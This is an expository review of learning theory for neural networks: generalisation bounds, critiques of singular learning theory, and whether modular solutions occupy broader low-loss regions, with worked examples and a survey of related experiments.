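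If C = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the learner's total error over a million labels exceeds the reference network's by at most 2,000 bits, or 0.002 bits per label. This bound holds even if the source of the inputs changes along the way.

The networks have to be close on all inputs because an average over the training source would miss differences elsewhere. If the training photographs include no blue cubes, a network that agrees with the reference on all other photographs but is confidently wrong about blue cubes has no excess loss on the training source, so it counts towards V(ε). Once blue cubes appear, this network gives the correct labels almost no probability, and the step with 2^(−Nε) fails. We can leave out inputs that we are sure will never occur, which may reduce C. But if the reference network matches the true source, C is never smaller than the number of bits for the corresponding in-distribution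 volume, because being close on all inputs is a stricter condition. Bushnaq suggests that C would tend to be smaller, which seems to be a slip.

The bound does not guarantee good predictions immediately after a change. Suppose the first million photographs were taken outdoors and the next 500 indoors. The bound allows all 2,000 extra bits to fall on the indoor photographs, which is 4 bits per label, whereas assigning each label probability one half would give a loss of only 1 bit. The learner also keeps updating on the correct labels, unlike a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The bound is useful only if some reference network predicts well in both settings and takes up a reasonable share of the prior.

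The claim that such networks do take up a reasonable share is an unproved conjecture. Bushnaq compares the network learner with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that averages the predictions of all computer programs and gives much more weight to short ones. The method's total error exceeds the unavoidable error by at most the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the labels. Bushnaq shows that a similar bound holds when time and memory are limited, relative to any program that runs within those limits. The conjecture is that a network learner satisfies nearly the same bound, with a fixed extra term for describing a computer inside the network and a small tolerance per label.

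Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since the definition of a network used in the proof also covers families of polynomials. It may be true for architectures that can simulate a computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. The main obstacle in Bushnaq's attempts at a proof was that the unused parameters must not disturb the simulated program, whatever their values. The attempts gave bounds that multiply the program's length by a factor greater than 1.

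### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that the theory can't explain why neural networks generalise. An explanation would have to account for a network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some of the functions that fit the training data rather than others. This bias depends on the prior and on which function each parameter setting computes, but Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any suitable model, including models biased towards absurd functions. Skalse calls the result "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees good predictions only relative to the learner's own implicit bias. Skalse adds that classical theory already explains generalisation from unlimited data.

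Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters. Its constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse claims that x⁴ has a lower learning coefficient (λ) than simpler polynomials that fit the same data point, but this appears to be wrong. If the inputs vary enough to distinguish the polynomials, each of the five polynomial coefficients adds 1/2 to λ, whether or not its correct value is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial.

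The general point doesn't depend on this example, and Lau and colleagues give one that does work, partly in response to Skalse. A model has a single parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes

w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function, such as returning the input unchanged, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The learning coefficient is 1/2 at f₁ but only 1/16 at f₂. If the average squared difference between the two functions is 1, about 56 per cent of the settings come within 0.0001 of the lookup table, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the simple function. Low λ therefore means that a function is easy for this model to represent, not that it is simple in general. Lau and colleagues find the example contrived and think it possible that low λ does track simplicity in neural networks, but they don't prove it.

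Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, replied to Skalse by separating two questions. The first is how any model with more parameters than examples can generalise. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, apart from gaps such as the infinite-data limit and the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. Murfet agreed that the theory is far from answering this and that some introductions had given readers the wrong impression.

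Murfet still considered the theory useful because it reduces the harder question to a more specific one. The expected loss of a network drawn at random from the Bayesian learner's final distribution is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the drawn networks' predictions vary. We can then ask why L₀, λ and ν are low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reduction is relevant and not trivial, but preferred to study directly which functions take up the most parameter settings. Skalse also expected low λ to go with simplicity in real networks, and objected only that the theory doesn't derive this.

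The upper bound on λ for ReLU networks that Wang and Yang use provides part of the missing derivation, because it applies to neural networks specifically. If a small network computes the right answer, then λ is also low in a large network. But the bound does not explain why natural tasks should have such small solutions.

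## Does modularity make solutions broader?

Twice the learning coefficient works as a count of the parameters that matter near a solution. If modular solutions have a lower count than non-modular ones with the same loss, they are broader, and a Bayesian learner will prefer them. Wentworth's argument about narrow interfaces gives an informal reason to expect modular solutions to have a lower count.

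### Free parts behind a fixed interface

To illustrate the argument in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, suppose a module has 50 parameters and passes on one number for each of 20 training photographs. Keeping these 20 numbers fixed imposes at most 20 conditions on the parameters. That typically leaves at least 30 directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the rest of the network, so the loss is flat along all of them.

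Steven Byrnes objected that a whole network is also one module, so the argument seems to apply equally well to a network that isn't modular. Wentworth agreed, and was not entirely convinced by the argument for the same reason. Another commenter replied that a network needs several modules before it counts as modular. But Bushnaq pointed out that the argument still requires showing that a pair of modules with n/2 parameters each has more freedom than one module with n parameters. The pair might have less, because we now demand particular behaviour in two places instead of one.

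Counting the conditions supports Bushnaq's worry. Suppose a network has 100 parameters, one output and 20 training photographs. Keeping the output fixed on every photograph imposes 20 conditions, which leaves 80 free directions if the conditions are independent. Now suppose the network consists of two modules of 50 parameters each, and the first passes one number to the second. If we also keep that number fixed on every photograph, each module has 20 independent conditions and 30 free directions, for a total of 60. These 60 are all among the original 80, because we have only added conditions. Wentworth's argument therefore gives a lower bound on the freedom of a modular network, but no reason to think that other networks have less.

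The interface between modules can also change. In an example from the discussion of *Hessian and Basin Volume*, one module finds the average colour of a fruit, and another uses it to work out the fruit's type and ripeness. The first module can express colour in any coordinates, because the second can compensate. If colour consists of three numbers and the network handles them linearly at the interface, this gives nine free directions, one for each entry of a 3 × 3 matrix. An interface of one number gives only one. Wider interfaces have more of this freedom, but they usually also have more parameters that matter.

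### Breadth as a count of features

*Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* starts from the curvature of the loss instead of from modules. Let the loss be half the squared error, summed over the training examples:

L = ½ Σ (f − y)².

Differentiating twice gives

∂²L/∂θⱼ∂θₖ = Σ (∂f/∂θⱼ)(∂f/∂θₖ) + Σ (f − y) ∂²f/∂θⱼ∂θₖ.

When the network fits every example exactly, f − y is zero and the last sum disappears. Each entry of the Hessian is then the inner product of two derivatives of the output, which we compute by multiplying them on each example and adding up the results.

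The earlier example, f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, has the features 1, x and cos x. Training inputs of −π, 0 and π give this Hessian.

| | 1 | x | cos x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| **x** | 0 | 19.7 | 0 |
| **cos x** | −1 | 0 | 3 |

Its eigenvalues are 19.7, 4 and 2, so the loss rises in every direction. If the training inputs are 0, 2π and 4π instead, cos x is 1 for all of them, so the features 1 and cos x are identical on the training data. Raising θ₀ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount then changes none of the training outputs, so one eigenvalue is zero.

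Moving along a direction that is flat on the training data may change the network's outputs a great deal on other inputs. At x = π, for example, raising θ₀ by δ and lowering θ₂ by δ changes the output by 2δ. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps because it shrinks parameters that have no effect on the training outputs, and so makes the network ignore kinds of variation absent from the training data. That is often sensible, but it doesn't recover the missing information. If the three correct training answers are all 1, the smallest weights that fit them are θ₀ = θ₂ = ½, and the network outputs 0 at x = π. This is wrong whether the rule is a constant, which gives 1 there, or a cosine, which gives −1.

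The critic had asked what a "feature" is, and Bushnaq replied that it is the function from the network's input to the activity of a neuron or a combination of neurons. Bushnaq also doubted that losses used in practice have terms linking different outputs. The usual classification loss does have such terms. For two classes with predicted probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, the mixed second derivative with respect to their scores is −pᵢpⱼ. These terms change the curvatures, but dependent features still give flat directions, because a parameter change that affects no output can't affect the loss.

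Bushnaq and colleagues make the connection to neurons more explicit for deep networks, where the derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the sending neuron's activity multiplied by the receiving neuron's effect on the output. Suppose that, on all the training data, one neuron's activity is the sum of two others' in the same layer. If the layer feeds ten neurons, this dependence gives ten flat directions.

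They find another source of freedom in ReLU neurons that are active on exactly the same training examples, since the network can mix the signals of such neurons and undo the mixing in the next layer. Four neurons that are always active together provide up to 16 free directions, two separate pairs provide up to 8, and four neurons with different patterns provide only the 4 ordinary rescalings. Both sources give a network more freedom when it represents fewer quantities or performs fewer distinct operations. Dividing those operations into modules does not itself add freedom from either source, and the second source gives the most when all the neurons share one activation pattern.

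### When different inputs produce the same activity

In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, Vivek Hebbar (2022) looked at whether derivatives become dependent because a network discards information. In a network with one output, each training example has a gradient of that output with respect to all the parameters. If these gradients are linearly dependent, the examples impose fewer separate conditions on the parameters.

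Discarding information makes this more likely. Suppose that 100 photographs of cubes all produce the same activity in some layer, and that only 20 parameters come before it. The gradients for the later parameters are then identical for all 100 photographs, so the full gradients differ only in the 20 early parameters and together span at most 21 dimensions. Near this solution, the photographs impose at most 21 independent conditions to first order, instead of 100. This links abstraction to flatness, but it requires the early part of the network to be small. With 1,000 early parameters, the 100 gradients could all be independent despite the identical activity.

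Dependent gradients also don't guarantee that the parameters can change without affecting the output. Suppose a network's only output is a² + b² and the correct answer is zero. At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero, so the Hessian has two flat directions, but any movement away from that point changes the output. Hebbar acknowledges that a large set of equivalent solutions implies dependent gradients, but not the reverse.

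A commenter objected that the mathematics used only standard facts about smooth functions, and so was unlikely to give a new insight about deep learning. The commenter also warned that "information loss" could become just another name for dependent gradients. Both concerns also apply to the Hessian calculation, since it holds for any smooth f. A proof that training is more likely to produce certain networks would have to use facts about their layers, their starting weights or gradient descent.

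Hebbar's experiments were discouraging. In networks with about 20 parameters and 4 training examples, the number of free dimensions did not predict very well which solution training found. In further tests on very small datasets, adding parameters made training less likely to find a solution with dependent gradients, although the networks generalised more consistently. Hebbar later stopped believing the precise claim was relevant to practical networks, and thought only an approximate version might be worth saving.

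### Free directions that interfere

None of these calculations compares modular with non-modular networks. Bushnaq and colleagues attempt this comparison with a heuristic argument about whether a network can use its free directions at the same time.

The loss w₁²w₂² is zero at w₁ = w₂ = 0. We can change w₁ alone or w₂ alone without raising the loss, but changing both to 1 raises it to 1. The settings with zero loss therefore form a cross, not a plane. If both parameters range from −1 to 1, only 5.6 per cent of the settings have a loss below 0.0001, whereas all of them would if the two free directions did not interfere.

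Free directions in two fully separate modules can't interfere in this way. Let the modules have separate inputs, outputs and parameters, so that the total loss is L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂), with neither part below zero. If each part is below ε/2, the total is below ε, and if the total is below ε, so is each part. The volume V of low-loss settings therefore satisfies

V₁(ε/2) V₂(ε/2) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V₁(ε) V₂(ε).

Since V₁ and V₂ shrink like ε^λ₁ and ε^λ₂, up to logarithmic factors, V shrinks like ε^(λ₁+λ₂). The modules' effective parameter counts therefore add, and so do their numbers of free directions. For example, two modules of 50 parameters, each with an effective count of 20, give a network with an effective count of 40 and 60 free directions.

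This partly answers Byrnes, because separate modules keep free directions in different modules from interfering, and a network with a given set of free directions is broadest when they don't interfere. But an undivided network has its own free directions, and may have more of them, so the comparison Bushnaq asked for in 2022 is still missing.

### The cost of a connection

Suppose the second module uses variables v₁, …, v_m that the first module computes. A change inside the first module cannot interfere with the second if it leaves all these variables unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the first module's loss, equal to the average squared change in each variable over the training data. Each connecting variable adds conditions, and so tends to reduce the number of free directions.

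They state that the effective parameter count of the whole network, with the parameters between the modules fixed, is then exactly the sum of the two modules' counts. This seems to be wrong. Suppose the first module multiplies its input by a, the second multiplies the result by b, and the output should equal the input. Keeping the connecting variable fixed requires a = 1, and the second module then requires b = 1, which gives a count of 2. But the network gives the right output whenever ab = 1, so the true count is 1. As in the fruit example, the second module can compensate for changes in the first. The sum is an upper limit on the effective count, and the method can overstate how much freedom a connection removes.

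Connections also differ in strength. Suppose that a variable v reaches the second module through a weight w, and that a change in the first module alters v by δ. The loss rises by about w²δ², so to keep the rise below ε, δ must be smaller than √ε/w. Stronger connections therefore restrict v more tightly. Bushnaq and colleagues convert this into a cost on a logarithmic scale:

cost = 1 − 2 log w / log ε.

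The unit is the number of free directions that a connection of weight 1 removes. They assume this number is about the same for every variable. For ε = 0.0001, the rule gives these values.

| Weight of the connection | Largest allowed change in v | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.032 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic rule, two connections of weight 0.032 cost as much as one of weight 0.1, although their weights add up to only 0.064. If we applied a measure such as the Q score directly to the weights, the pair would count as the weaker link. The best division of a network into modules under the logarithmic rule is the one with the lowest total cost for the connections between modules.

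The comparison depends on the threshold. With ε = 0.000001, the two weaker connections have a total penalty of 1.0 and the stronger one has a penalty of 0.67, so the same network could divide into different modules at different thresholds. The rule also leaves out the combined effect of many weak connections. At ε = 0.0001 a weight of 0.01 has no penalty, but if a hundred variables with such weights all change by 1, the loss can rise by 0.01, a hundred times the threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that the connecting variables restrict the network independently. They expect this assumption to fail in practice, and offer the rule as a rough starting point.

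### The parameters between modules

The most serious gap in Bushnaq and colleagues' argument, which they acknowledge, is that it keeps all the parameters between the modules fixed. They have not worked out what happens when those parameters can vary too, so they can't conclude that more modular networks reliably have lower effective parameter counts. They accept that the broadest low-loss solutions may typically be non-modular, but say they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have an advantage.

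Leaving out the weights between modules can make a modular solution look broader than it is. One example is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and eight weights, which must return both inputs unchanged. In the modular solution, each input has its own hidden neuron and output, and the four weights between the two chains are zero. If those four stay fixed at zero, only the product of the weights along each chain matters, so the effective count is 2. If all eight weights can vary, they must also keep each output independent of the other input, and the count rises to 4. A tangled solution, in which one hidden neuron computes the sum of the inputs and the other their difference, also has a count of 4, so the modular solution is no broader by this measure. Both solutions could be called modular if modules are defined by directions, but then the example has no difference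 in modularity for a theorem to explain.

Reusing a neuron can give the non-modular solution an advantage. Suppose a network has one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs. Both outputs should stay at zero up to the same threshold and then rise with a slope of 1. The eight parameters are an input weight and a bias for each neuron, and four output weights. In the modular solution, each output has its own neuron. Two thresholds and two slopes have to be right, so the effective count is 4. In another solution, one neuron supplies both outputs and the other is inactive on all the training data. Only one threshold and two slopes have to be right, so the count is 3. All eight parameters can vary in both counts.

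A network that computes a result once and reuses it can therefore be broader than one with a separate module for each place the result is needed. This resembles the race between pathways, in which shared pathways also won. It is consistent with Bushnaq and colleagues, who say that particular non-modular networks may have lower counts, and it gives a reason for some of them to have an advantage. A theorem that modularity makes solutions broader would need to exclude tasks with shared parts or define modularity so that reuse counts as modular.

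*Investigating Basin Volume with XOR Networks* describes an experiment in which the parameters between modules could vary. The researchers trained three small networks to compute exclusive-or, copied them into one larger network and trained that further. The internal structure did not change, and each of the three parts still computed exclusive-or when removed. They tried this only once. The result suggests that a modular solution can be stable, but the three parts already solved the task, so there was little error left to drive change. A non-modular solution with a similarly low loss might have been just as stable.

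Their other experiments tested whether training could find exclusive-or at all. With two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, training usually reached only 75 per cent accuracy. When they grouped the final parameters of 100 runs by similarity, the largest cluster seemed to consist of these failures. With a third hidden neuron, training succeeded much more easily. In about 70 per cent of 20 runs, they could then remove one hidden neuron without changing the answers. In at least one of the other runs, two neurons computed the same function and both contributed to the output, so removing one caused errors, which doubling the other's outgoing weight fixed. These results concern spare neurons more than modules. How often training reaches a cluster also depends on the starting weights, so the size of a cluster doesn't measure the volume of a low-loss region.

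*Broad Basins and Data Compression* directly examines the loss around a solution, using an exclusive-or network with nine parameters. The loss was much flatter along the two Hessian eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues than along two random directions. A program could also trace paths between connected minima by moving in directions where the eigenvalue was zero. These results confirm that such networks have free directions, but they don't connect those directions to modules.

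### Testing the logarithmic measure

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested whether the logarithmic rule finds meaningful modules in trained networks. They first replaced each layer's neurons with new directions in activation space. They dropped directions that hardly varied or hardly affected the next layer, and chose the rest so that each should interact with few directions in the next layer. They then divided the strength of each interaction by that of the weakest interaction the network needed for high accuracy, and took the logarithm. Finally, they used an algorithm to search for the division into modules with the highest Q score on these logarithms.

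They tried the method on five transformers that add two numbers modulo 113. Such networks represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so the modules should separate the frequencies. This worked in some networks, but not reliably. The clearest result came from one network they selected from the five, with an adjusted setting for module size. The theoretical paper concludes that the new representation is modular on toy models, which overstates these results.

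The new directions did better at reducing the number of interactions. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues compared them with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. In small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the new directions always needed fewer interactions to preserve accuracy, and about 25 between each pair of layers were enough. In the addition networks, they needed fewer in the attention layer in all five networks, but fewer in the other layer in only three.

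One direction in each layer of the image classifier largely separated animals from vehicles. When the researchers set the value along this direction to the average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. The increase is evidence that the network uses the direction. It does not show that the method improves classification, because the intervention gives the network part of the answer.

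The method did not work well on two language models, GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M. In GPT2-small, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1, but they could remove nearly as many when they used principal components instead. The new directions were also no easier to interpret. The researchers concluded that the method in its current form is not suitable for large language models.

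Arora, Wu and colleagues later found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can be a better unit than this work assumed. In the fully connected layers of language models, neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which learn new features from a network's activity. A change of directions may therefore be less necessary for finding modules in these layers. But neither set of experiments measured breadth, so even with a reliable method of finding modules, researchers would still need to test whether modular networks have lower learning coefficients.

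### Evidence from volume

Recent evidence is mixed on the last step of Bushnaq's original argument, that more general solutions are broader. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* reports that regions of parameter space where networks generalise badly are smaller, which supports this step. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that other experiments seem to contradict it. In those experiments, researchers drew random weights until a network fitted all its training data, and the resulting networks generalised poorly.

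A related claim is that more complex networks occupy smaller volumes. EleutherAI's *Inductive Bias* reports a failed attempt to replicate this with 100 random starting points for each design. Larger weights and more layers should make a network more complex, but they did not reduce the volume around the starting point.

These experiments compare networks by how well they generalise or how complex they are, not by modularity. A direct test would take several networks that compute the same function with different degrees of modularity, and estimate the volume around each at the same threshold. All the parameters would have to vary, including those between modules, and some tasks should have parts that a network could reuse.
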